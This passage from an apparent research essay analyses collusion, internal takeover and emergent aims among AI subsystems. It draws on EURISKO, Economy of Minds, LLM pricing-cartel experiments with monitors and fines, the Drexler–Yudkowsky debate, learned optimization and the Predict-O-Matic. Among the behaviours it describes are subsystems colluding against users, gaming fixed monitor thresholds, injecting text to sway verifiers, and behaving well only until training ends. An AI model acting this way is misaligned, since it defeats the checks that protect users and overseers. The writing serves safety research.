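Banning self-reward wouldn't have been enough, because two rules could reward each other instead. Miller and Drexler also describe a less obvious arrangement, the kickback. If one judge consistently gives a rule high scores, the rule gains by passing some of its resources to that judge, because they give those scores more weight without needing to change them.

Suppose two judges score a rule at 900 and 300, and the system averages their scores, weighted by each judge's resources. If the judges have equal resources, the average is 600. If the rule's kickbacks leave the first judge with three times the resources of the second, the average rises to (3 × 900 + 300) / 4 = 750, although neither judge has changed its score.

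Subsystems can come to collude without anyone planning it. If rules distribute resources at random, the ones that happen to support judges that rate them favorably will score higher and survive.

### Collusion, cooperation and shared error

Collusion requires at least two parties, whereas the cheating in EURISKO involved a single self-crediting rule. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they only observe and match one another's actions.

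Coordination among subsystems is collusion only when it is undesired, so identifying it requires knowing why the designer separated the parts. A planner and an executor that pay each other for useful work are coordinating for their joint gain, as the designer intended. If a proposer and a checker coordinate for their joint gain, they defeat the purpose of having a checker. We therefore can't identify collusion from behaviour alone, a difficulty that Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem and list as unsolved.

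Shared errors can also look like collusion. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. Both will miss the same fault 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies with the same blind spots. The copies would then jointly approve flawed work ten times as often as independent checkers would, and a colluding pair might do the same.

Changing a checker's partner or reward is one way to tell collusion from a shared blind spot. If the checker approves the same flawed work with an unfamiliar partner, even when it would gain by objecting, it probably can't detect the fault. If its approval depends on its partner or reward, collusion is more likely. The distinction matters because using more varied models should help with shared blind spots but won't necessarily remove a reason to collude.

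### Why closed loops go broke

To prevent collusion among EURISKO's rules, Miller and Drexler proposed a conserved currency, like the one in the later Hayek machine, which rules would use to pay for computing time and one another's services. Payments inside a group leave its total unchanged, so the group can get richer only through payments from outside. This is true of any group of rules, whatever they do, so the designer doesn't have to identify the colluders.

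Suppose two subsystems hold 20 units between them, and each pays rent of 1 unit per round. They praise each other's work and pay each other for the praise. These payments only move units between them, so rent still reduces their total by 2 units per round, and they run out after ten rounds.

If they also deceive the external funder into paying 3 per round for worthless work, they have 20 + *n* instead:

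| Income from the funder per round | Change in total per round | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | +1 | 30 |

After 100 rounds at 3 per round, they would have 120. In a system where wealth buys offspring, they would also have multiplied.

The funder can stop this without catching every deception. If it refuses to pay in a third of the rounds, the pair's average income falls to 2 and they only break even. If it refuses in half of them, they lose an average of 0.5 per round and last about 40 rounds.

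A conserved currency makes the system depend much less on the many judgements made inside it and more on the funder's judgement of the results. This is an improvement because a designer can concentrate on protecting the funder's judgement, but it doesn't make the funder any harder to fool.

Competition tends to bankrupt gullible buyers inside the system, but it doesn't bankrupt a gullible funder, because the funder supplies the currency. Miller and Drexler expected wary buyers to drive out much of the fraud in a computational market, but they listed fraud and monopoly among the problems that would remain. Eliminating fraud would require, at the least, understanding every way one component can make a promise to another. Recognising a monopoly would require deciding what counts as an industry and as an anti-competitive practice.

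### A cartel's combined wealth

Qi and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument for Economy of Minds. A single subsystem that keeps overbidding goes broke, but colluders can keep it solvent by passing it money, so the quantity to track is the group's combined wealth.

For a group *S*, leaving rent aside, the change in combined wealth over a stretch of work is:

Δ*W*ₛ = rewards to members + bids that outsiders pay to members − bids that members pay to outsiders or the house

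Payments between members don't appear because they cancel out.

In the earlier example, a planner bids 3, an executor bids 6, a verifier bids 8 and a right answer earns 10. If the executor and the verifier collude, together they pay the planner 6 and collect 10, so they gain 4. If the verifier bid 80 instead, the executor would make 74 and the verifier would lose 70, but the pair would still gain 4. If the answer is wrong, they lose 6 together, whatever the verifier bids.

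According to the lemma, a cartel dies out if every group of its members that might survive can expect to lose money to the outside. In the proof, the combined wealth of the members still in the system falls on average until at least one goes broke, and the same argument then applies to the rest.

Collusion can continue even if the cartel as a whole loses money. Suppose one of three colluders loses 4 per round to outsiders, while the other two together gain 1 from the funder. The cartel loses 3 per round, and the first member eventually goes broke. The other two can then carry on, together gaining 1 per round.

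Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a surviving group may persist or even form a monopoly if it doesn't lose money externally. Bankruptcy then selects among cartels instead of among individual subsystems. The lemma also sets no time limit for bankruptcy. A cartel with savings of 1,000 that loses 0.5 per round would last about 2,000 rounds and could influence many decisions in that time.

The accounts don't show whether subsystems are colluding or cooperating honestly. An executor and a verifier that gain 4 by solving a problem have the same balance as a pair that gains 4 by deceiving the funder.

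### When colluders can rely on each other

Even when subsystems could gain by colluding, each might gain more by betraying the others. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. *Comparative Ecology* uses a version in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

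Programs that interact repeatedly can do better by cooperating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs played each other for about 200 rounds per match. A very simple program called Tit for Tat won both. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Miller and Drexler took this as a hopeful sign for trade between programs. But the same result is worrying if the two players are a proposer and a checker, because cooperating with each other can mean colluding against the user.

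Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. Keeping to the deal yields an average of 3 / (1 − *p*) points, and defecting at once yields an average of 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Keeping to the deal yields at least as many points when *p* is one half or more. When *p* is 90%, it yields 30 points, compared with 14 for defecting.

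Real cartels depend on more than repetition. Idowu and colleagues list several other conditions that help them:

- few members, who can observe one another
- high stakes and clear mutual gains
- barriers that keep newcomers out
- a way to detect and punish members who cheat
- weak monitoring from outside

### Would highly capable subsystems collude?

Designers can choose many of these conditions. Drexler has argued for years that they can therefore prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, most recently in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He contrasts two sets of conditions:

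| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| Collusion works even if some defect | One defector is enough to ruin it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and limited visibility |
| Everyone knows the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

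Drexler argues that good engineering already favours conditions that make collusion harder. To get reliable answers, a designer would have several different systems make proposals and others criticise them, and any one critic might expose a deception. Components would communicate only where they needed to. Fixed models that handle one problem at a time would have no shared history on which to base collusion. In his design, AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, but people choose which plans to use.

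Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all get a better outcome by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to succeed in setting them against one another. Each could predict the others' behavior, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. If they could coordinate by reasoning alone, limits on communication would offer little protection.

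Copies are the clearest case. If a copy assumes that its twin will make the same choice, it cooperates even in a single round, because mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1. The same reasoning can apply to systems that are only similar. Suppose a player expects the other to match its choice with probability *q*, and treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, but a trained system might do so.

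Drexler answers that a designer should treat several copies as a single source of information, and that many roles call for systems that aren't copies. A critic can differ from the system it criticises in its training, information and goal.

How much protection additional systems provide against collusion also depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The conspiracy then has a 90% chance of surviving with two members but only a 36% chance with 20. If all the members are copies that would make the same decision, the conspiracy has a 95% chance of surviving regardless of its size.

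### What the dispute is about

Part of this disagreement is about what each side has to prove. Drexler claims that some arrangements of capable systems would not collude, so examples of arrangements that would collude don't refute him. Yudkowsky accepts that a suitable set of superintelligences could exist, but he doubts that present training methods would produce one.

He also accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but asks what people could do with them before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler thinks people could use them to make the world more secure before more dangerous systems arrived, because systems limited to bounded tasks can still be excellent at engineering, planning and finding weaknesses in defences. This part of the dispute is about timing and how much capability the work requires, and has little to do with collusion.

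The deeper disagreement is about whether highly capable systems will have goals of their own. Yudkowsky's argument depends on each system caring about some outcome beyond its current task, so that 20 of them have something to gain by cooperating. Drexler thinks an intelligent system can be a service that answers a question or completes a task and has no further aim. Such services would have no reason to cooperate against their users.

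If that is the crux, giving subsystems lasting stakes weakens Drexler's case. A budget that carries over between tasks gives a subsystem something to gain from future rounds and makes a partner's past behaviour worth remembering. Persistence is one of the four tests for a stake, but it also makes collusion easier. So does similarity, which Economy of Minds adds by running every subsystem on the same model.

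The form of the reward can offset some of this. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's and Bob's rewards always added up to 1, so no deal could raise both. Bob attacked Alice's solutions even though they shared weights, so copies of a model don't automatically collude, at least at that level of capability. The protection would fail if both copies valued something other than the reward. Even some people who find Drexler's general argument convincing expect two superintelligent debaters to collude.

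### Experiments with simulated markets

The best evidence on collusion between language models comes from simulated markets. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), copies of DeepSeek-R1 ran competing firms in a Bertrand game, in which firms set prices and customers respond. The firms tended to settle on prices above the competitive level without any agreement, even when the models were instructed not to collude.

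Colluding on prices is harder than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one way to cooperate. Firms in a pricing game can choose from many high prices and have to settle on compatible ones without communicating. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 agents that kept written notes colluded on prices, but weaker models struggled. The DeepSeek agents didn't need separate notes, apparently because their written reasoning served the same purpose.

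Critics can object that collusion is easier in a small, stable game than in real markets, which have changing demand, unequal costs and new competitors. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets also have features that help firms coordinate, such as predictable seasons and familiar rivals. Both points seem right, so although the experiments show that models can reach collusive prices, we can't infer from them how often this would happen in practice.

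A second line of experiments uses the Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had language models run two firms that each made two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods for 40 per unit, while its rival's cost for that good was 50. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity.

We can work out what each firm gains by dividing this market:

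| | Each responds best to the other | Each makes only its cheaper good |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's output of its cheaper good | 46.7 | 60 |
| A firm's output of its dearer good | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The first column shows the Nash equilibrium. In the second, each firm has a monopoly on one good and earns 356 more per round, while customers buy less at higher prices. In all ten runs that Lin and colleagues reported with unequal costs of this kind, the firms moved towards dividing the market this way, though they often produced more than a monopolist would.

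### Public rules and fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of market to test whether rules could prevent collusion. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms in six pairings, three of which used the same model for both firms. The firms couldn't send each other messages, but each saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept its own notes and plans.

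The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, the firms simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a fixed text that banned collusion and market division. The third added a monitor and a published schedule of penalties. After each round:

1. A conventional program, with no language model in it, checked the public figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good or the firms changing production in step.
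2. If the figures crossed a threshold, the program opened a case.
3. A second component applied the penalty in the published rules and recorded it in a log that nobody could rewrite.
4. Both firms received a notice about their status, the penalties and how to return to good standing.

A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of 200. The last resort was a temporary suspension, during which the firm could produce nothing. A firm that improved for two consecutive rounds earned a credit it could use to lower its fine level.

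The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss from that penalty. In the example above, Δπ is 356. A fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion only if the chance of a penalty is at least 56%. With a fine of 75%, the chance must be at least about 26%. These figures count only one round's fine, so the threat of further penalties would lower the required chance.

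Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The rating measured how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each good, compared with the Nash equilibrium. If the firms in the example divided the market completely, each good's market would be 86% more concentrated than in equilibrium, which is enough for a rating of 4.

| Condition | Mean rating | Rated 3 or 4 | Rated 4 |
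|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitor and penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The penalties lowered the mean rating for all six pairings. The ban in the prompt had no consistent effect. With the ban, the rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok ran both firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

The threat of penalties alone did not make the firms follow the rules. The monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. Average total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, partly because of the fines.

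The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because the monitor penalised firms for the same kinds of market pattern that the rating measured. A firm that learned to keep its figures below the thresholds would get a better rating whether or not customers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

The ratings also can't fully separate collusion from shared error. Two firms could both specialise too much because their models follow the same crude rule of thumb, without either responding to the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some apparent collusion between simpler learning programs came from poor exploration. Still, dividing the market hurts customers whatever the cause, and the penalties reduced that division.

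Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error colluded reliably until the researchers penalised prices above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty rose and approached zero when the penalty was large.

Another approach is to reward the first colluder that reports the others. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents a similar reward, with smaller benefits for later reports, so that each has a reason to report before its partners do. This could work for subsystems too, but like any reward for catching faults, it would need protection against false reports.

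### From competing firms to parts of one system

Like these firms, two subsystems may interact many times, use the same model and see each other's actions. Users rely on rivalry between subsystems for an honest check, much as customers rely on rivalry between firms for a low price. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper to the Cournot study, that testing agents one at a time can miss this kind of problem. Each agent may pursue its assigned goal faithfully, and the harm appears only when they interact.

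The firms had less at stake than a trained or funded subsystem would. As in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiment, their payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, though notes and market history carried some effects from one round to the next. Training subsystems on their own rewards could make collusion more likely, since programs that learn to set prices from their profits have learned to collude, but it could also make the subsystems more competitive, as it did with Bob.

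The Cournot study tested only a small part of Drexler's argument. Without rules, pairs of models from different companies had an average rating of about 3.2, compared with about 3.0 for pairs that used one model, so mixing models did not prevent collusion. But both firms had the same job and the same kind of goal, whereas Drexler recommends opposing roles, many participants and decisions without a shared history. A more direct test would erase the firms' notes, hide their past production from each other or add a third firm that gains by undercutting them.

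A designer has more control over subsystems than a regulator has over firms. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is hard to punish an AI agent that somebody can copy or alter very easily, because it is unclear when the copy or altered version counts as a new agent. Within one system, the designer can record every version. But if subsystems share weights, a training penalty for one that colluded also affects those that did not.

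Collusion may be harder to detect inside an AI system than in a market. The Cournot monitor could compare production with a calculated equilibrium, but there is no equation for how often an honest checker should approve a plan. A designer could plant faults in some plans and measure how many the checker reports. Disputes about values, such as how much a wetland is worth, don't have even that kind of benchmark.

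The monitor in the Cournot study also had the advantage that it could not join a cartel, because it was a fixed program with no reward, budget or ability to learn. But for the same reason, it could not adapt if the firms found a new way to collude, and somebody outside would have had to rewrite its rules. Lenat's protected level in EURISKO had the same limitation.

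## One subsystem taking control, and subsystems with aims of their own

A subsystem that can't find partners to collude with may be able to take control by itself. In an internal takeover, one subsystem or its descendants start deciding what the whole system does. This isn't always bad, because one part may be better than the others at most of the work. But the other parts then have little leverage, however much they stand to lose.

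### Routes to control

In a system with budgets, the most obvious way for one subsystem to take control is through wealth. Suppose every subsystem bids a tenth of what it owns, much as Holland's rules did. One subsystem owns 60 and bids 6, while another owns 40 and bids 4. Winning an auction earns the richer one 6.5 and would earn the poorer one 8. The richer subsystem wins every auction and grows until it owns 65, when its bid equals its income. The poorer one is better at the job but never gets a turn, and rent eventually bankrupts it.

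Economy of Minds prevents this by fixing each bid. Wealthy subsystems still produce offspring, though, and newcomers win their first auctions, so a lineage can spread even if no single subsystem grows more powerful. Rewriting failed subsystems works against this, as does adding variants of the original subsystems when the population falls below a minimum. When Qi and colleagues used the economy to design how a chip should run a neural network, a planner's lineage produced two successful offspring and dominated the auctions on one part of the network. On another part, both offspring of a wealthy subsystem that summarised earlier attempts went bankrupt.

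Wealth may concentrate more easily in software than among people. Miller and Drexler point out in *Comparative Ecology* that a good business idea can make its owner rich, but the idea can't own money or pay for more space in people's brains. A successful program in a computational market can keep what it earns, buy more computing power and copy itself.

A subsystem can also gain control by inflating its own rewards, as Humphrys's robot showed, or by changing what other subsystems believe. In *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an essay for MIRI, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant imagine an agent with two parts. One forms beliefs about the world, and the other acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, fooling the other part may be easier for it than improving the world, just as a cleaning robot could cover its dirt sensor instead of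 cleaning.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that this agent is not very realistic, but they draw from it the useful lesson that a design should not depend on its subsystems being about equally powerful. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes, such as images, and another tries to detect them. If the detector catches every fake with complete confidence, all the fakes get the same score, and the first network can't learn which ones were slightly better.

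A subsystem that could change the arbiter could take control by that means alone. In most of the designs above, the arbiter is a fixed program, but in Economy of Minds a language model decides which subsystems are eligible to act, based partly on text that the subsystems have written. Suppose an executor bids 6, a verifier bids 8, and an answer-writer bids 12 but is eligible only when the work looks finished. If the executor's text shows that the work still needs checking, the verifier acts next and the executor gains 2. If the executor writes that the work is complete, the answer-writer becomes eligible, outbids the verifier and pays the executor 12, so the executor gains 6. The answer-writer takes the loss if the answer is wrong. Selection would then favour executors that declare the work finished too early, at least until the answer-writers ran out of money.

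### A generalist and an executor

Qi and colleagues tested whether one subsystem would take over by adding a generalist to their finance task. It could use all four tools, while each ordinary subsystem could use only one. The generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th of the 30 training tasks, then shrank back to a single subsystem for the rest of training. The specialists in company filings and web searches kept multiplying, and late in training there were roughly five to eight of each.

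The researchers attribute this to how the prompts changed. The generalist's prompt filled up with broad advice, such as covering every year in the question, tracing each number to its source and checking that the result was plausible. The filings specialist's prompt focused on that agent's typical mistakes, such as taking a figure from the wrong fiscal year or from one division instead of the whole company. A specialist could therefore do better on its narrow job.

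This is some evidence that having more tools isn't enough for a subsystem to take over. But the generalist ran on the same language model as the specialists, so it was not better at reasoning. A subsystem with a much stronger model might beat each specialist at its own job. The number of copies is also an imperfect measure of control, because one subsystem that bids high can win many auctions.

The science experiment came closer to a takeover. Eleven of its 40 training tasks succeeded, and descendants of one executor handled nine of those. Over five generations, the executor's prompt grew from four instructions to eight, which included looking for symmetries, testing special cases and substituting the answer back into the original equations. Some of these instructions developed during work on cosmology and dark matter problems, and the executor's descendants later used them in chemistry and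 biology.

The figure of nine out of eleven overstates how close this was to a monopoly. An executor took part in every successful task for which the researchers list the sequence of steps, so some lineage of executors was bound to have a large share. If training started with only one executor, most later ones would have been its descendants. Planners and answer-writers also kept their own roles. The executor had largely absorbed the verifiers' checks, but verifiers still acted twice in a ten-step solution to a late task about a receptor in nerve cells.

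The lineage seems to have spread because its prompts worked, without any subsystem seeking control. Relying on one lineage was still risky, because the executor's descendants would have inherited any faulty check that a mutation introduced, and the verifiers that might have caught it were now acting less often.

### What encapsulation protects

Miller and Drexler thought that software could rule out takeovers by force. Human societies need police to prevent theft, and then need someone to keep the police from abusing their power. In software, encapsulation prevents a component from reading or changing another's data directly. It can only send a request, which the other component handles with its own code. According to *Comparative Ecology*, components under such rules "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light", so the system needs no police and nobody to oversee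 them.

This argument works well for bookkeeping. In Economy of Minds, an ordinary program keeps the accounts, and a rich subsystem cannot take money from a poor one. Somebody has to write that program correctly, but this doesn't require ongoing negotiation.

The idea of one subsystem taking control works less well for neural networks that share weights, because one role can change how another behaves without sending it a message or breaking a rule. Suppose two roles share one adjustable number, and the first does best when it is 1 and the second when it is 0. If training minimises the squared distance from each role's ideal but gives the first role nine times as much weight, the number settles at 0.9, much closer to the first role's ideal than to the second's.

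Subsystems could also manipulate each other through the messages they exchange. A conventional program can treat an incoming message purely as data, but a language model reads its instructions and other subsystems' messages as one stretch of text, and may follow an instruction contained in a message. A proposer could therefore write something that changes how the verifier judges the proposal. The designer could add another model to screen messages, but that model would have to read them too, so it could be manipulated in the same way. Restricting messages to a few fixed options would help, but it would also prevent subsystems from explaining their objections.

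Encapsulation also leaves room for deception. Miller and Drexler simulated a population of programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in Axelrod's tournaments. "Suckers" always cooperated, "con men" always defected, and the rest played Tit for Tat. Programs with higher scores had more offspring. The con men took over for a while by exploiting the suckers, but they lost their advantage as the suckers disappeared, and Tit for Tat drove them to extinction.

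We can work out when the con men gain ground. Let *s*, *c* and *t* be the population shares of suckers, con men and Tit for Tat. Ignoring the first round of each match, the average scores per round are:

- Con man: 5*s* + *c* + *t*
- Tit for Tat: 3*s* + *c* + 3*t*

Deceptive programs outgrow wary ones when gullible programs (*s*) outnumber wary ones (*t*), but not otherwise. In an AI economy, deceptive subsystems can therefore persist if the designer keeps replacing bankrupt subsystems with equally gullible ones.

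### Selfish genes and their suppressors

A similar problem has existed in genomes for much longer. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism. A parent with two versions of a gene normally passes each to half its offspring. Some versions reach more than half, for instance by killing sperm that carry the other version. Other selfish elements, called transposable elements, copy themselves or move within the genome, and make up 30% to 80% of it in many animals and plants. Selfish elements are widespread across the tree of life (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026, *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*), yet most organisms still function well.

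The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that a "parliament of genes" keeps selfish elements in check. When one of them harms the organism, most other genes lose too, so selection favours any gene that suppresses it. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this for elements that spread by distorting one of the organism's traits. Let *t* be the element's transmission advantage, *c* the share of offspring that the organism loses through the distortion, and *s* the share it loses through the cost of suppression. Then:

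- The selfish element spreads from rarity if *c* < *t*(1 − *c*).
- A suppressor spreads if *s* < *c*.

In one version of their model, an element of strength *k* has a transmission advantage of *k* and costs the organism *k*/2 of its offspring. If suppression costs 10%, the results are:

| Strength *k* | Offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy | Offspring lost | Does a suppressor spread? |
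|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | No |
| 0.3 | 65% | 15% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | Yes |

Weak elements survive because they aren't worth suppressing. Stronger versions get into more offspring, so selection tends to strengthen the elements until suppressing them becomes worthwhile.

Scott and West also considered how many genes are on each side. Let θ be the share of the genome that gains from the distortion. If selfish elements and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is roughly

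*k*θ / (1 − θ)

In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus could both gain from having more daughters. The share of the genome that gains, θ, is about 0.04 in this case, so selfish elements of strength 0.6 would cause an average distortion of only 0.025. If half the genome gained, the average would be 0.6. The size of the genome makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more selfish elements and more suppressors in the same proportion.

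An AI system can copy some of this protection but may lack the conditions that make it work. All the genes in an organism lose if it has no offspring, whereas subsystems with separate rewards may lose little when the whole system does badly. Genomes also had a very large number of generations to evolve suppressors, while Economy of Minds trained on at most 100 tasks in the runs described earlier. A few subsystems can also be a large share of the whole. If two of 14 gain from a distortion, θ is 0.14, far above the values Scott and West calculated for real genomes.

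Whether a harmful subsystem can spread also depends on how it is copied. Ågren and Clark explain that selfish genetic elements generally need sex and outbreeding to spread. In an asexual lineage, an element can't move to new hosts, so it dies out if it makes its lineage less fit. A subsystem that developers copy from one AI system into others is more like a gene in a sexual species, because it can spread even if it harms each system it joins. If developers instead selected whole systems and kept their parts together, each subsystem's survival would depend more on how well the whole system does.

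Crossing two species often reveals suppressed selfish elements, because the offspring may inherit an element without the gene that suppressed it. Similarly, a subsystem could behave well only because a particular verifier catches its cheating, then misbehave when a developer moves it to a system without that verifier. Suppression can also fail for a long time. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish elements that have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years.

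### What a subsystem learns to pursue

The danger discussed so far is that a subsystem gets too much of what the designer rewards it for. A subsystem may also come to pursue a different goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Demski and Garrabrant summarise.

Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. On a hard enough problem, the network it finds might itself search for good actions, using an objective of its own. That objective must lead to high scores during training, or training would have selected a different network. But it probably won't match the designer's objective, because the network needs something simpler to aim at. If training rewards good pizza, for example, the network may aim to knead dough and chop ingredients. Similarly, evolution selected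 our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people want many other things, and some use contraception.

Suppose a designer trains an environmentalist subsystem on maps where 98% of the wetlands are on flat ground. A subsystem that keeps roads off flat ground will protect nearly all of them and get nearly full reward. In a region where most wetlands are on high plateaus with steep approaches, it might send the road through them. The reward was right, but the subsystem learned to pursue a goal that matched it only in training.

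Splitting a job into parts creates more chances for a subsystem to pursue aims of its own. A system that builds houses might give one subsystem the job of building stairs. That subsystem should care about stairs only as part of a house, or it will fill the house with them. But if it has to understand everything that makes a good house, splitting the job has achieved little. Demski and Garrabrant also ask how to give a subsystem the goal of doing a task, rather than the goal of convincing the rest of the system that it has done it.

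More testing can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, and printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. A designer who can't understand the code watches the output instead. Even a short program can print a trillion 1s before its first 0. Let *BB*(*L*) be the largest number of 1s that any program of length *L* can print before its first 0. To be certain that an unknown program of that length is safe, the designer would have to watch it print more than *BB*(*L*) 1s. *BB*(*L*) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the designer can't even work out in general how long to wait.

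That is the worst case, and most programs are not built to fail at the last moment. But a capable network that had its own objective and knew it was in training might behave well until training ended, so that training would not change it. It would then fail when failure did the most damage, and a good average score would be little help in predicting those failures.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" explores how such aims could arise in a machine with a harmless goal, making accurate forecasts. The story's main problems, as quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, are that people act on the forecasts and so change what happens, and that anyone who can bet on events has a reason to cause them. A trader could bet on something unlikely, such as jelly beans flooding the streets,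 and then arrange it.

Parts of the machine can have the same incentive if training rewards them as a market rewards traders. Suppose a contract costs 5 and pays 100 if an event happens, and the event has a 5% chance. A trader with no special knowledge breaks even on average. But if the trader can raise the chance to 50% by influencing what the machine tells people, each contract will pay 50 on average.

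Near the end of the story, a cluster of connections inside the machine has begun to think strategically. It sometimes manipulates the output for purposes other than accuracy, which makes the forecasts slightly worse. Training keeps it anyway because the information it provides improves the forecasts more than the manipulation harms them.

Economists have studied the market version of this problem. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade on the result of a vote and then take part in it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a related result by Othman and Sandholm about decision markets, which use forecasts to choose between options. In some of these markets, a trader who knows the truth and doesn't care which option wins can still profit by getting a worse one chosen.

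To see how, suppose a system will choose whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success, and it pays traders only for improving the forecast of the chosen plan:

| | Current forecast | True chance | Average payment for correcting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 75% | 80% | 0.0025 |
| Plan B | 40% | 60% | 0.04 |

The payment here is the square of the correction's size, which is what a trader earns on average under a standard scoring rule. Correcting the forecast for plan B pays 16 times as much as correcting the one for plan A, but only if the system chooses plan B. The trader can lower the forecast for plan A to 55% without losing anything, because that forecast will never be tested, and correctly raise the forecast for plan B to 60%. The system then picks the worse plan, even though the trader is paid only for accuracy and gains nothing from the plan itself.

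A similar problem can arise with a single forecaster. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model which maximises accuracy has an incentive to find predictions that are both self-fulfilling and very likely to come true. For example, a bank might have a 2% chance of failing if the forecast is 2%, and a 98% chance if the forecast is 98%, because the high forecast makes customers panic. Either forecast is correct once people have heard it. The expected squared error is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, in both cases, so a forecaster scored only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive. It does have a reason to avoid a self-fulfilling forecast of 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25.

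People paid for forecasts have sometimes behaved like the traders in the story. *Real-Life Examples* describes a 2017 poll from an unknown firm that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a US senator. On a betting site, the price of a contract on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted to move the market, though he thought trolling was more likely, and the firm denied trying to move it. In a contest to predict which scientific papers would replicate, the organisers found that a coordinated attack accounted for about a third of the survey responses in one round.

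Whether an AI forecaster learns such behaviour depends on its training. If it trains only on past events, its forecasts can't change those events, so training never rewards it for influencing them. The danger is greater when it keeps learning from events that happen after people have read its forecasts.

The strategic cluster also rests on the questionable assumption that a subsystem's manipulation will survive training if its work is useful enough. Standard training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the score, so if different weights produce the useful information and the manipulation, it should keep the information and weaken the manipulation. By contrast, an economy of subsystems keeps or removes each subsystem as a whole. A subsystem that earns 10 per task for useful work and loses 2 through manipulation is still 8 ahead, and could survive until a competitor did the same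 work without the manipulation.

### Avoiding removal

A subsystem that can go bankrupt can survive without aiming to. In Economy of Minds, a subsystem's actions depend on its prompt and the state of the task, and its wealth is not among its inputs. The evolved executor's eight instructions are all about doing science well, with no mention of money, rent or removal.

Selection can still produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation. In Qi and colleagues' cloud-computing task, an evaluator used up official tests on changes that made no difference to the score. A later version ran preliminary checks and requested an official test only if an improvement seemed likely. The training procedure had rewritten the evaluator's prompt after a failure, so the change came from that rewrite rather than from the evaluator learning to protect its budget.

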